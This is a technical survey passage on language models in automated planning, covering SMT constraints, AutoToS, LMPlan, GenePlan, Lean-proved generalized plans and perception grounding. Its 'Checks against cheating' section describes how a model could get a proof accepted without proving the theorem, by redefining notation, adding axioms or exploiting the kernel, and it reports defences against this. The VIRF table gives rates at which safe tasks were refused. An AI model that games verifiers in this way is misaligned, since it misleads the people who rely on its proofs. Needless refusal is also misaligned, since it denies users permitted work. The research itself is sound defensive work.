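PDDL is awkward for requests such as planning a trip, where the main difficulty is fitting dates, opening hours and a budget all at once rather than finding a long sequence of actions. La Malfa and colleagues see the calendar, meeting and trip tasks in their table as problems of this kind. Their PDDL system raised GPT-5-mini's average on the three tasks from 38.0% to 51.5%, but gave the stronger models no clear benefit.

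An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is often a better fit. It takes a list of constraints that can combine logic with arithmetic, and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. The language model writes the constraints. Rosa and colleagues cite earlier work in which such tools made planning more reliable than having the model write plans directly. Tantakoun and colleagues describe one system that passes constraints to an SMT-based planner for robots, and another, TRIP-PAL, that turns travel information into tables and then into PDDL.

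For a task such as Spanner, the constraints must cover a fixed number of steps. If the solver shows that no six-step plan exists, a longer one may still exist. Planning a trip with a fixed number of days doesn't have this problem.

Suppose someone wants to spend three days in Lisbon, four in Rome and five in Vienna, in that order, on a ten-day trip. The model could write these constraints:

```
leave_lisbon  = arrive_lisbon + 2
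leave_rome    = arrive_rome + 3
leave_vienna  = arrive_vienna + 4
arrive_lisbon = 1
leave_vienna  = 10
arrive_rome   = leave_lisbon
arrive_vienna = leave_rome
```

The solver finds that the traveller should fly to Rome on day 3 and to Vienna on day 6. The last two lines count each travel day as a day in both cities. If the model instead starts each stay on the day after the flight, the trip takes 12 days, and the solver correctly proves that the constraints have no solution.

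The same ambiguity affected the trip-planning benchmark. Its reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure. This may explain much of GPT-5.4's very low score, with and without a planner. The planner couldn't correct the misunderstanding because it was already in the file the planner was given.

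Many SMT solvers can also list a small set of conflicting constraints. In the 12-day version, this list would include the two lines about travel days. If the system translates those lines back into English, the user can see that it counts the days incorrectly.

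## Having the model write the search code, the heuristic or the general strategy

Systems that translate each request into PDDL and loops that ask for plans and check them both call the language model again for every new task. Every call costs money and gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Katz, Kokel and colleagues, in *Planning in the LLM Era*, argue for calling the model only while building a planner for a whole domain. The model writes a program that people can test, fix and sometimes prove correct, then run on any number of tasks without the model.

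A program written by the model can define the search space for an ordinary search algorithm, estimate how far each state is from the goal, or turn any task in the domain directly into a plan. An error in the search space can lead to an invalid plan, whereas an error in the estimates usually only slows the search. A program that produces plans directly does not rely on a search, so any guarantee has to come from checking each plan or from a proof about the program.

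### Successor functions and goal tests

In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues define correctness for the two basic search procedures. Let f(s, a) be the state reached by taking an applicable action a in state s.

- A goal test is sound if it returns false for every state that isn't a goal state. It is complete if it returns true for every goal state.
- A successor function is sound if every pair (a, s′) it returns for a state s is a real transition, so that s′ = f(s, a). It is complete if it returns all the real transitions from s.

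If both procedures are sound, every plan the search finds is valid. If both are also complete, breadth-first search finds a plan whenever one exists, and its "no plan" answer is reliable.

In Spanner, the part of a successor function that tightens nuts could look like this in Python:

```
if place == gate:
    for spanner in carried & useable:
        for nut in loose:
            yield (("tighten_nut", spanner, nut),
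                   (place, carried, useable - {spanner},
                    loose - {nut}))
```

Leaving out `- {spanner}` makes the function unsound, and allowing bob to pick up a spanner only with empty hands makes it incomplete. These errors have the same consequences as they do in a PDDL domain. But some incomplete functions do no harm. If the inner loop considered only the first loose nut, the search would still find a plan, because bob can tighten the nuts in any order.

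In an earlier method, Thought of Search, a language model wrote both functions and a human expert reported errors until the code was right. The resulting searches solved every task in the tests. AutoToS, the system that Cao and colleagues built, replaces the expert's feedback with automatic tests. Someone who knows the domain still has to supply the test cases, but doesn't have to read the code. The system has four steps, shown here for the Game of 24:

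1. The model writes the successor function and the goal test.
2. A program runs the goal test on states for which the answer is known. The state [24] is a goal, but [24, 1] is not, because one number is left over.
3. The program runs a search with both functions on a few example tasks. It stops any function that takes more than a second and checks that the successor function doesn't alter the state it was given. It can also apply a quick test for obviously wrong transitions, such as whether each step leaves exactly one number fewer. If the search finishes, the program checks that it really reached the goal.
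4. Optionally, the program checks that the successor function returns some known successors. From [6, 4], for example, these include [24], [2] and [−2].

After a failure, the model receives the state and the wrong result, and must explain the mistake before rewriting the function. The program then repeats the earlier checks. Cao and colleagues allowed at most ten model calls per function.

One failure in the Game of 24 was a goal test that accepted [24, 1], which ends the search one operation too early. Two of the models also wrote successor functions that mishandled duplicate numbers. Adding 1 and 4 in [1, 1, 4, 6] should leave 1, 5 and 6, but the code removed every copy of the numbers it used, leaving only 5 and 6. The test in step 3 catches this because the state has lost two numbers instead of one. In another case, the successor function left out ten of the possible results from the same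 four numbers, and step 4 listed the missing ones for the model.

The table shows the average share of tasks solved over five trials, with the quick transition test switched on. In Blocksworld and Sokoban, a task counted as solved only if the solution was the shortest possible. The averages after testing exclude trials in which the code never passed the tests.

| Domain | GPT-4o, first code | After testing | GPT-4o-mini, first code | After testing |
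|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 70% | 100% | 26% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Small crosswords | 40% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 76% | 93% | 0% | 97% |
| Logic puzzles | 100% | 100% | 49% | 100% |

GPT-4o needed between 2.0 and 5.8 calls per domain on average, about as many as GPT-4 had needed with a human expert. For the Game of 24, the average was 3.4 calls, and the resulting code solved all 1,352 test games. Tree of Thoughts, by contrast, calls the model many times for each game.

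### Errors that pass the tests

GPT-4o's Sokoban code passed every test but scored 93%, so some of it must have been wrong. Llama 3.1 70B did worse when Cao and colleagues ran Sokoban without the quick transition test. Its code checked for walls but not for stones, so the player could move onto a stone and one stone could move onto another. The code passed all the unit tests but solved none of the tasks correctly. A test that no two objects share a square would have caught the error.

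Such a test catches only the errors its author thought of. For Blocksworld, Cao and colleagues compared the number of clear blocks with the number of blocks on the table, which should be equal because every tower has one top and one bottom. Several models wrote code that didn't check whether the hand was empty before lifting a block off another. If the hand already holds a block, the code replaces that block with the new one, and the old block vanishes. Under the usual Blocksworld rules, the two counts still match after this illegal move, so the test misses the error.

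Tests can reveal errors in a function but can't show that none are left, because the function has to work on far more states than anyone can test. Cao and colleagues therefore validated every solution the searches returned. This makes the whole system sound, but a "no plan" answer can still be wrong, because a validator can't detect a successor state that the function failed to generate.

If a correct PDDL file exists, a planner can derive both functions from it exactly, so a language model doesn't need to write them. AutoToS is most useful for problems that nobody has formalised. For these, the correct rules may exist only in an expert's head, and the system can access them only through the tests. People still have to decide how to represent a state.

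### A bad heuristic costs only time

Breadth-first search takes too long on large tasks, and Cao and colleagues left such tasks out of their tests. To solve them, a search usually needs a heuristic. Greedy best-first search always continues with the state that has the lowest estimated distance to the goal. For Spanner, a model might write this estimate:

h = walks left to the gate + loose nuts + spanners bob still has to pick up

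The program adds 1,000 if too few usable spanners are left for the nuts. In the initial state of the two-nut task, h is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, which is the exact distance to the goal. Greedy search takes seven states out of the queue before it finds the plan, while breadth-first search goes through nearly all of the 20 reachable states.

If the model gets the heuristic's sign wrong, the search explores the states with the highest h first and visits all nine dead ends before it reaches the goal. The plan it returns is still valid and the search is still complete, because the heuristic changes only the order in which the search explores states. On a large task, though, the search might run out of time.

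The one exception is when the heuristic returns infinity for a state. This is supposed to mean that the goal is unreachable, so many planners discard the state. Suppose the program returns infinity whenever bob carries fewer usable spanners than there are loose nuts, without counting the spanners that still lie ahead. The initial state then gets infinity, and the search ends immediately without a plan. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a small piece of code that replaces infinity with a large number. The paper proves that greedy search with any heuristic wrapped in this way is sound, and that it is complete if the number of states is finite. However, the search can no longer skip states from which the goal really is unreachable.

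Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (NeurIPS 2025) use a language model to write a Python heuristic for each domain. The prompt contains the domain file, some example tasks and sample heuristics for other domains. The model writes several candidates, and the system keeps the one that does best on small training tasks. *LLM-Generated Heuristics for AI Planning* (2025) instead has the model write a new heuristic for every task. This tailors the heuristic to the task, but the model must be called for every task instead of once per domain.

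### Heuristics compared with policies

Chen and colleagues used a similar procedure in their planner LMPlan, but also had the models write policies. A policy is a program that takes the current state and the list of applicable actions and returns one of the actions. LMPlan applies that action and runs the policy again in the new state, until it reaches the goal or no action is applicable. If the policy returns an inapplicable action, LMPlan picks a random applicable one instead. Every plan LMPlan returns is therefore valid, so it doesn't need a separate validator. But LMPlan with a policy alone is not complete, because applicable actions can still lead to a dead end or an endless loop.

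The test had 90 tasks in each of ten domains, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task. Chen and colleagues copied the results for Corrêa and colleagues' heuristics from the earlier paper, which used different processors and covered only eight of the domains.

| Domain | LAMA | Heuristics of Corrêa and colleagues | LMPlan, heuristic | LMPlan, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 61 | 66 | 33 | 90 |
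| Childsnack | 35 | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Ferry | 68 | – | 59 | 90 |
| Floortile | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 63 | 90 |
| Rovers | 67 | 32 | 32 | 12 |
| Satellite | 89 | – | 60 | 90 |
| Sokoban | 40 | 30 | 32 | 0 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 | 46 | 90 |
| Transport | 66 | 59 | 55 | 90 |

On the eight domains they share, the heuristics of Corrêa and colleagues solved 373 tasks and LAMA solved 400. In Spanner, they solved more than twice as many as LAMA, whose estimate only partly accounts for spanners wearing out. A heuristic written for Spanner can count the usable spanners. But a model may still write a poor heuristic. LMPlan's heuristic for Blocksworld solved half as many tasks as the one from the earlier paper.

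The policies either solved every task in a domain or did badly. Over all ten domains they solved 563 of 900 tasks, compared with 557 for LAMA and 397 for LMPlan's heuristics. A complete search is useful when the model hasn't found a working strategy, as in Rovers and Sokoban. Chen and colleagues also combined the two programs in a search with two queues, one ordered by the heuristic and one filled with the states the policy suggests. This search is complete, and it beat the heuristic alone in eight domains, tied in Floortile and solved four fewer tasks in Transport. For each domain, the best version of LMPlan tried the policy and the combined search on small training tasks, then used whichever did better. It solved 630 tasks.

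On several Transport tasks, the policy's plans were up to 100 times as long as LAMA's, partly because the policy sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones.

Models can also improve heuristics that work in any domain. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) describes a system that has a model repeatedly rewrite heuristics and keeps the best versions. One of these solved more test tasks than any standard heuristic in the comparison. It adds two penalties to FF, a widely used heuristic that ignores the facts actions delete. Another run started from a heuristic that gave no guidance and arrived at FF, which suggests that the models had memorised it.

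### What an optimal plan requires

Greedy search may return a plan that is longer than necessary. A\* search returns an optimal plan if the heuristic is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost.

Suppose a task has one plan with five actions and another with seven. After the first action of the short plan, four actions remain, but the heuristic returns 8. A\* adds this to the cost so far and gets 9. If the estimates along the other plan are exact, the sum there stays at 7, so A\* follows that plan to the end and returns it. The plan is valid but not optimal, and a validator would accept it. Chen and colleagues didn't use A\* with the generated heuristics, because they aren't guaranteed to be admissible.

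One way to guarantee an admissible heuristic, meaning one that never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal, is to limit what the model can write. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026), the model writes a program that picks small parts of each task, called patterns. For each pattern, the planner ignores the rest of the task and computes exact distances to the goal. Leaving out part of a task never raises the cost of its best plan, so the heuristic is admissible whichever patterns the program picks. A poor choice only makes it less informative. In five of seven domains, the programs did at least as well as the best standard method of choosing patterns.

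Another way is to verify each suggestion the model makes. *LM-Landmarks*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, does this with *landmarks*, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. In Spanner, bob must be at the gate at some point, so `(at bob gate)` is a landmark. LAMA estimates the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks still to be achieved (*The LAMA Planner*, 2014). A false landmark would distort this count. For example, a model might propose that bob must carry spanner3, although two other spanners would do.

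LM-Landmarks checks every proposal in the *delete relaxation*, a simplified version of the task in which actions add facts but never delete any. The usual check removes all the actions that could make the proposed fact true. If the goal is then unreachable in the simplified task, which is easier than the real one, it is also unreachable in the real task, so the fact must be a landmark. For example, bob can't tighten a nut once every walk that ends at the gate is removed, so `(at bob gate)` passes.

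This check never accepts a false landmark, but it can reject a true one. In the two-nut task, bob needs both spanners, so carrying spanner1 is a landmark. But spanners don't wear out in the delete relaxation, so bob could tighten both nuts with spanner2, and the check rejects the landmark. Rejecting a true landmark leaves the search with less guidance but doesn't affect the guarantees.

Counting verified landmarks isn't necessarily admissible either, because a plain count counts two actions when a single action achieves two landmarks. An admissible version has to divide that action's cost between the landmarks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi prove that their heuristic stays admissible when the verified landmarks are added. On eight competition domains, LM-Landmarks solved 3.1 percentage points more of the tasks than LAMA and explored 37% fewer states.

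### Programs that write whole plans

A generalized plan is a program or strategy meant to solve every instance of a domain. In the systems described here, it takes a task as input and outputs a complete plan, usually without search. In the Spanner domain, for example, the strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate, then use a different one for each nut.

In an earlier method by Silver and colleagues, a language model described such a strategy in English and then wrote it as a Python program. Even a perfect program was useless if the strategy was wrong, so Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, test the strategy before the model writes the program. The model first writes the strategy as pseudocode, an outline of the program. It then follows the pseudocode itself, without running code, to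 produce plans for six small tasks, and VAL checks them. In Logistics, the first version of the pseudocode included taking a package to the airport by truck but omitted unloading it before it goes onto the plane. VAL rejected the resulting plan, and the model traced the error to the missing step. A plan can also fail because the model made a mistake in following correct pseudocode.

Once the strategy works on the six tasks, or the revisions are used up, the model writes several Python programs, debugs them on the same tasks and keeps the best. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the programs solved an average of 82% of the test tasks in 17 domains. A standard greedy search with the FF heuristic solved 98% within 30 minutes per task. But on tasks that both solved, the program was faster 97% of the time, and its plans were on average only 1.1 times as long as the search's. Writing the programs for all 17 domains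 cost about $5.50.

In 14 of the domains, at least one of three runs produced a program that solved every test task. These programs came with no guarantee, but the researchers analysed each one by hand and concluded that it solves every task its domain's task generator can produce, whatever the task's size.

The method still depends on meaningful names. In the seven domains that Silver and colleagues had used, GPT-4o's programs solved 76% of the tasks on average. The average stayed the same when the researchers disguised the domains, for example by turning a ferry that carries cars into a squirrel that carries nuts from tree to tree, but it fell to 35% when they used meaningless names such as "action_1".

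*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) evolves Python programs to produce plans that are short as well as valid. It keeps a population of ten programs, which the model combines and modifies to write new ones. VAL checks their plans on five to ten training tasks, and the programs with the shortest average plans survive. A failed task counts as a very long plan. In the evaluation, a method's score on each task was the length of the shortest known plan divided by the length of the method's plan, or zero if it didn't solve the task. GenePlan averaged 0.91 over eight domains, close to the 0.93 that LAMA achieved with 30 minutes per task. GPT-4o programs written without evolution averaged 0.64.

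Evolving a program took about 11 minutes and $1.82 per domain, and it then needed half a second per task. Whether that saves time depends on the number of tasks. If writing the program takes T_gen seconds, a planner takes T_planner seconds per task and the program takes T_program, the program is faster overall when the number of tasks is more than

T_gen / (T_planner − T_program)

In a difficult trading domain, two tasks were enough. In a simple hiking domain, it took 355.

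GenePlan does not guarantee that its plans are optimal or valid on new tasks. When the domains used meaningless names, it solved no tasks in any of the eight domains. It also failed on every Sokoban task, because no simple strategy for Sokoban is known. The model tried to write a search algorithm instead, while Fast Downward solved most of the tasks with its existing search algorithm.

### A proof for every Spanner task

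In 2026, Stein and colleagues automated the analysis they had previously done by hand. In their new system, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, writes a generalized plan in Lean and a proof that the plan works. Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the plan and its proof can be written in the same language.

A Python program first converts the PDDL domain into Lean. Each predicate becomes a function that returns true or false, and each action gets a function for its preconditions and another for its effects. The conversion follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so GPT-5.6 Sol can't misstate what the actions do.

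The proof also needs an exact description of the tasks that the program must solve. PDDL has no way to express this, so people write it in Lean as *validity constraints*. The ones for Spanner include:

- There are at least as many spanners as nuts.
- The links between locations never lead back to a location bob has left.
- Every nut is loose at the start.
- The goal requires every nut to be tight.

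GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a program of about 100 lines that does the following:

```
repeat, at most once per object in the task and once more:
    pick up every usable spanner at bob's location
    walk to the next location, or stop if there is none
for each loose nut:
    tighten it with a usable spanner that bob is carrying,
    or skip it if he has none
```

The limit on the first loop ensures that the program always stops. On the two-nut task, it returns a valid plan with seven actions.

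The theorem to prove looks like this, slightly simplified:

```
theorem solveComplete (s : State) (g : Goal)
    (h1 : ValidInit s) (h2 : ValidGoal s g) :
    ValidPlan (solve s g) s ∧
    SatisfiesGoal (runPlan (solve s g) s) g
```

Here `solve` is the program, and `ValidInit` and `ValidGoal` are the validity constraints. Despite its name, `ValidPlan` means only that the plan is executable. The last line adds that the plan ends in a state that satisfies the goal. The theorem is therefore that the program returns a valid plan for all of the infinitely many tasks whose initial state and goal meet the constraints.

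For Spanner, an informal argument shows why this is true. The path never revisits a location and can't contain more locations than the task has objects, so the first loop always gets bob to the gate. He picks up every spanner on the way, so he arrives with at least as many usable spanners as there are loose nuts. Tightening a nut lowers both numbers by one, so he never runs out while a nut is still loose. The formal proof needs far more detail, including facts a person would take for granted, such as that walking doesn't loosen a nut.

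Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. A rejected proof goes back to the model with the error message. The result doesn't depend on how the model found the proof or how many attempts it needed. Users have to trust the kernel and the converter, but not GPT-5.6 Sol.

"Complete" has a narrower meaning here than for breadth-first search, because it applies only to tasks that meet the constraints. If a user runs the program on a task that doesn't meet them, such as the one with three nuts and two spanners, it tightens two nuts, skips the third and returns the plan. It never returns "no plan". Users should therefore check each task against the constraints first or run VAL on each plan.

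### Twelve proofs in thirteen domains

Stein and colleagues tested the system on 13 domains. For each, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program that solved all six debugging tasks after at most one correction. The proofs were much harder. In seven domains, the model wrote the complete proof at once and corrected it after errors. In the other six, it replied that the proof was too complex to write at once. The system then prompted it for a sketch that broke the proof into smaller statements, which the model proved and repaired one by one. This worked in five of the six domains. The table shows the times for six of the 13 domains.

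| Domain | Seconds for the program | Seconds for the proof | Model responses for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 36 | 495 | 3 |
| Logistics | 157 | 1,025 | 3 |
| Miconic | 204 | 1,302 | 11 |
| Spanner | 214 | 2,735 | 36 |
| Rovers | 307 | 2,914 | 45 |
| Transport | 239 | No proof | – |

The total time ranged from nine minutes for Heavy, a domain about stacking items by weight, to 54 minutes for Rovers. Spanner took 49 minutes, although its strategy can be stated in one sentence.

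The Transport program may still be correct despite the failure. It solved every task in the easy and medium test sets of the 2023 planning competition. But without a proof, these results support only a statistical estimate of how well it would do on similar tasks, while the proof for Spanner also covers tasks much larger than any in the tests.

### Checks against cheating

A language model that has to write a proof Lean will accept sometimes gets one accepted without proving the intended theorem. Stein and colleagues guard against three ways of doing this.

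The model might change the theorem, either directly or by redefining its notation. For example, if `SatisfiesGoal` became another name for "true", the last part of the theorem would need no proof. The system rejects code that changes how Lean reads later code, and checks that the final file contains the original theorem word for word.

The model might also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An axiom that asserts the theorem would make the proof one line long, so the system checks that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

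Code can sometimes get around Lean's kernel by exploiting the language's programming features or errors in how Lean processes a file piece by piece. To rule this out, the system rebuilds the finished file from scratch and runs a separate checker on it.

### What people still supply

People supplied the PDDL domains, the validity constraints, the invariants and the starting strategies. The strategies came from the earlier Python study, and Stein and colleagues checked them and revised them where necessary. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether the model could implement and prove a known strategy. The researchers also left out Beluga, where language models have trouble finding any strategy, and two domains in which it is hard to specify which tasks are solvable. The result of 12 out of 13 is probably too optimistic for domains like these.

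An invariant is a property that holds at the start and stays true after every action. For example, each nut is always either loose or tight. The model could infer invariants from the actions, but supplying them makes the proof easier. A wrong invariant usually causes a visible failure, because the model must prove that every action preserves it. But the initial state must also satisfy the invariants, so an overly strict one can exclude tasks the user wanted to cover.

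The effect of a mistake in the validity constraints depends on whether it makes them too loose or too strict. If someone forgets to require enough spanners, the theorem also covers the task with three nuts and two spanners, which no program can solve. The theorem is then false, so the kernel will never accept a proof of it. The user loses time and money but doesn't get a false guarantee.

If the constraints are too narrow, the model can prove the theorem, but the theorem covers fewer cases than the user thinks. For example, a constraint that every location has exactly one spanner would exclude a warehouse that keeps ten spanners on one shelf. The program might still work there, but the proof wouldn't establish that it does.

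In the worst case, the constraints contradict each other, for example by requiring every nut to be loose at the start and one nut to be tight. No task meets both requirements, so the theorem is true of every program, including one that always returns an empty plan. The kernel would accept the proof, and the checks against cheating would find nothing, because the model hasn't cheated. Evaluating the constraints on a few real tasks reveals the mistake, because none of the tasks satisfies them.

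## Connecting the plan's symbols to the real situation

Stein and colleagues' proof covers every Spanner task that has enough spanners, but Lean can't check whether a real workshop has enough. Suppose a camera supplies the initial state for the two-nut task, reporting spanner2 at location1, spanner1 at location2 and a spare, spanner3, in the shed where bob starts. The object at location2 is really a strip of grey tape. The plan takes seven actions whichever two spanners bob uses, so the planner may well choose spanner2 and spanner1 and leave the spare behind. VAL accepts the plan. Bob then reaches location2, finds the tape, and can't go back to the shed for the spare.

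Grounding connects a plan's symbols to real objects, facts and abilities. Here it fails because the camera misidentified an object. A plan can also fail because a fact has changed (someone borrowed spanner1 after the camera saw it), because an action doesn't do what its description says (the spanner slips and the nut stays loose), or because the task model leaves out something relevant (the path is flooded). A language model can introduce such errors when it writes the action descriptions, but so can an expert, whose description of `tighten_nut` probably leaves out rust too.

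In all these cases the planner and the validator work correctly on a wrong description, so the system needs information from sensors, trials or people.

### SayCan: useful times possible

One early approach was to estimate whether a robot could carry out an action in its current situation. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) did this with SayCan, a system for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the apple". For each skill, a language model gives the probability of that description as the next step towards the user's request. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, uses the camera image to estimate the skill's affordance, which is the chance that it would succeed now. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product. It then adds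 that skill's description to the language model's prompt and repeats the process until "done" has the highest product.

Suppose a user asks for an apple and there is none in view. With made-up numbers, two of the skills might score as follows:

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the apple | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find an apple | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

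The language model alone would have the robot grasp at an empty table. With the affordance, the robot looks for an apple first.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions with PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. In a mock kitchen, human raters judged that SayCan chose suitable skills for 84% of the instructions and that the robot completed 74%. Without affordances, 67% of the plans were right. Affordances helped most on the 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, raising the number of correct plans from two to seven.

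In the real kitchen, 81% of SayCan's plans were correct but the robot completed only 60% of the tasks, so about a quarter of the correct plans failed during execution. With added skills for using a drawer, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

The product doesn't account for later steps. In the shed, picking up spanner3 and walking to location1 are both easy, so both have a high affordance, even though the path is one-way. The affordance is also a learned estimate, and a network that misclassifies the tape as a spanner could give "pick up spanner1" a high chance of success.

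### Getting facts from images

A classical planner needs to know which facts are true, not how likely each skill is to work. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can supply these facts. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with having the same kind of model choose the actions itself.

One grounding method uses a template to turn each possible fact into a question, so `(holding bowl)` becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?" A vision-language model answers all the questions about the first image, and Fast Downward makes a plan from the answers. The system then queries the vision-language model about the preconditions before each action and the effects after it. If an answer differs from the task model's prediction, the system queries the facts again and makes a new plan.

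The test had 75 Blocksworld tasks and 75 tasks in a household simulator. The table shows the average success rates for five open vision-language models, across several versions of each method.

| Domain | Model chooses the actions | Model answers questions, planner plans |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 9% | 46% |
| Household | 34% | 5% |

In Blocksworld, every block is in the picture and the models recognised the facts fairly reliably, which was enough for the planner to work. In the household tasks, the robot saw only part of the scene and wrong answers accumulated. A model choosing its own actions could use general knowledge about houses, while the planner had only the answers it was given. The simulator gave both methods information about things out of view, so wrong answers about visible things were probably a large part of the problem.

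A vision-language model can classify most facts correctly and still get the whole state wrong. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports that such a model classified 86.7% of facts correctly in an experiment with a Franka robot arm (11 possible facts) and 98.5% in one with a pair of Kuka arms (13 possible facts). If errors were independent, the whole state would be right about 21% of the time in the first experiment and 82% in the second. At 99% accuracy per fact, the 28 facts of the two-nut Spanner task would all be right about three times in four. These estimates are rough, because errors tend to occur together and many facts don't matter to a given plan, but a single wrong fact can be enough to make planning fail.

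Some systems work in two stages. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) has a vision-language model first list the objects and then generate facts about them. If the first stage misses a spanner, the second stage has no name to attach facts to, so the planner can't use the spanner. If the first stage lists the tape as spanner1, the second stage may well add that spanner1 is at location2 and useable.

### Closed and open worlds

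A scene graph stores the result as a network, with objects as nodes and relations such as "on" or "inside" as edges. Some systems add an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules from which a program can derive further facts. In *OntoPlan* (2026), for example, one rule is that an object the robot carries is wherever the robot is. In one of its scenes, such rules expand 2,908 recorded facts to 19,394. The robot therefore has to observe far fewer facts, but the same rules can derive more false facts from a false one. If the graph wrongly records that bob is carrying spanner1, the program will conclude after every walk that spanner1 is wherever bob is.

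OntoPlan assumes that the whole scene is observable. If it isn't, the system needs a rule for unrecorded facts. Classical planning makes the *closed-world assumption*, which treats any fact missing from the state as false. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing fact is unknown unless something shows that it is true or false.

Suppose the camera can't see location2, and there is no spare in the shed. Under the closed-world assumption, location2 has no spanner, so the planner proves that the two-nut task is unsolvable, when in fact nobody knows yet. The assumption makes the planner incomplete here, but it remains sound because no plan can rely on a spanner that isn't in the state.

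Treating unseen facts as false can break soundness when an action requires a fact to be false. Many planners accept preconditions such as `(not (blocked location2))`. If nobody has looked, `(blocked location2)` is missing from the state and counts as false, so the planner sends bob down a path that may be blocked. The assumption is cautious only when an action requires a fact to be true.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, consider the closed-world assumption unsuitable for robots with an incomplete view of their surroundings. In their system, VIRF, a language model writes a household plan, and a logical reasoner simulates it under the open-world assumption using safety rules. A metal pot in a running microwave, for example, breaks one of these rules. If the plan is unsafe, the language model receives the chain of reasons and revises the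 plan. If the verdict depends on an unknown fact, such as what the pot is made of, VIRF asks the user.

| Method | Hazardous actions | Goals achieved | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| VIRF, rejecting without reasons | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning plus VIRF's diagnosis | 0% | 76.8% | 14.4% |
| VIRF | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

The comparison suggests that the diagnosis matters more than the loop, since a language model simply given the diagnosis did about as well as VIRF and refused fewer safe tasks.

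For this test, however, people had checked the scene facts by hand. VIRF's own image pipeline was 76.3% accurate on 30 scenes and took almost three minutes per scene. The 0% in the table therefore shows how well VIRF reasons from correct facts, which a robot using its own camera would not have.

Wu and colleagues also fed VIRF faulty scene facts, such as an object made of both plastic and metal, or a liquid of unknown type. It responded to each with a request for clarification. These errors appear in the data as contradictions or gaps, but a metal bowl recorded as plastic or a strip of tape recorded as a spanner does not.

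### Making a plan to find out

A robot can also check the real situation itself. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HUME, a system in which a language model writes down guesses that, if true, would make the goal reachable, such as "there may be a plate in fridge2". Each guess comes with the conditions for checking it, in this case that the robot is at the fridge and the door is open. The guess starts as "unknown", and the planner puts the check into the plan along with the ordinary actions. When the robot gets there, a vision-language model confirms or rejects the guess. If the guess is rejected, the system updates its guesses and plans again.

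The guesses can also be about what an action does, such as whether a certain button turns on the kitchen light, so HUME can find some gaps in the action descriptions too. But it accepts any guess that has no checking condition, and the vision-language model's judgments can be wrong.

*MemPlan* (2026) keeps the closed-world planner but changes its input. At every step, it builds a new PDDL problem from observed facts, a memory of earlier interactions, and guesses about objects that the goal needs. Statistics can improve on blind guesses. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), a language model has to reach a coin without being told how the rooms connect, but it may be told, for example, that room_2 is directly east of room_1 86% of the time.

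If bob can inspect location2 only by walking there, he learns about the tape too late, when spanner3 is already out of reach. Taking spanner3 and spanner2 instead also needs only seven actions and works whatever is at location2. A planner has no basis for preferring this plan unless it marks spanner1 as a guess, rather than treating all three reported spanners as equally certain.

### Active Epistemic Control

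Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, turns that preference into a rule: a system may use guesses to decide what to consider, but it must commit to a plan only on the strength of observed facts. The method keeps observations and predictions in two separate stores and works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several plans and lists the preconditions of each.
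2. For a precondition that nobody has observed, a predictor estimates the probability that it holds and how uncertain this estimate is.
3. If the probability is close to 50% or the uncertainty is high, the system queries the environment, for example by having the agent open a cupboard. The result goes into the store of observations.
4. Otherwise, the prediction goes into the other store, and the system discards the plans that conflict with it.
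5. When no preconditions are left to resolve, or the budget for queries runs out, the system takes the plan with the best score. It commits to this plan only if the preconditions have been observed or follow from observations, and the plan reaches the goal.

Let ε(p) be the probability that a query about fact p gives the wrong answer. Qu proves that the committed plan is feasible with a probability of at least

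1 − Σ ε(p)

where the sum covers the facts observed after the start. With five such facts and a 1% error rate for each, the plan works at least 95% of the time. The predictor's errors don't appear in the formula, because the final check never reads its predictions.

The predictor's errors affect which plans survive. Suppose one candidate plan uses spanner2 and spanner1, and another uses spanner3 and spanner2. The camera has observed spanner2 and spanner3 but not location2. The predictor gives a 95% probability that spanner1 is at location2, so the system makes no query and spanner1 stays unobserved. If the first plan scores better, the final check rejects it because of spanner1, and the system reports failure even though the second plan would have passed. If the predictor instead wrongly gives a high probability that spanner3 is worn out, the system discards the second plan before the check.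 The method may then try again with new candidates, but it gives up completeness to protect soundness.

More queries would prevent many of these refusals, but each one takes time and may change the situation. Qu notes that a query may be irreversible. For example, walking to location2 to look for spanner1 can make the task unsolvable.

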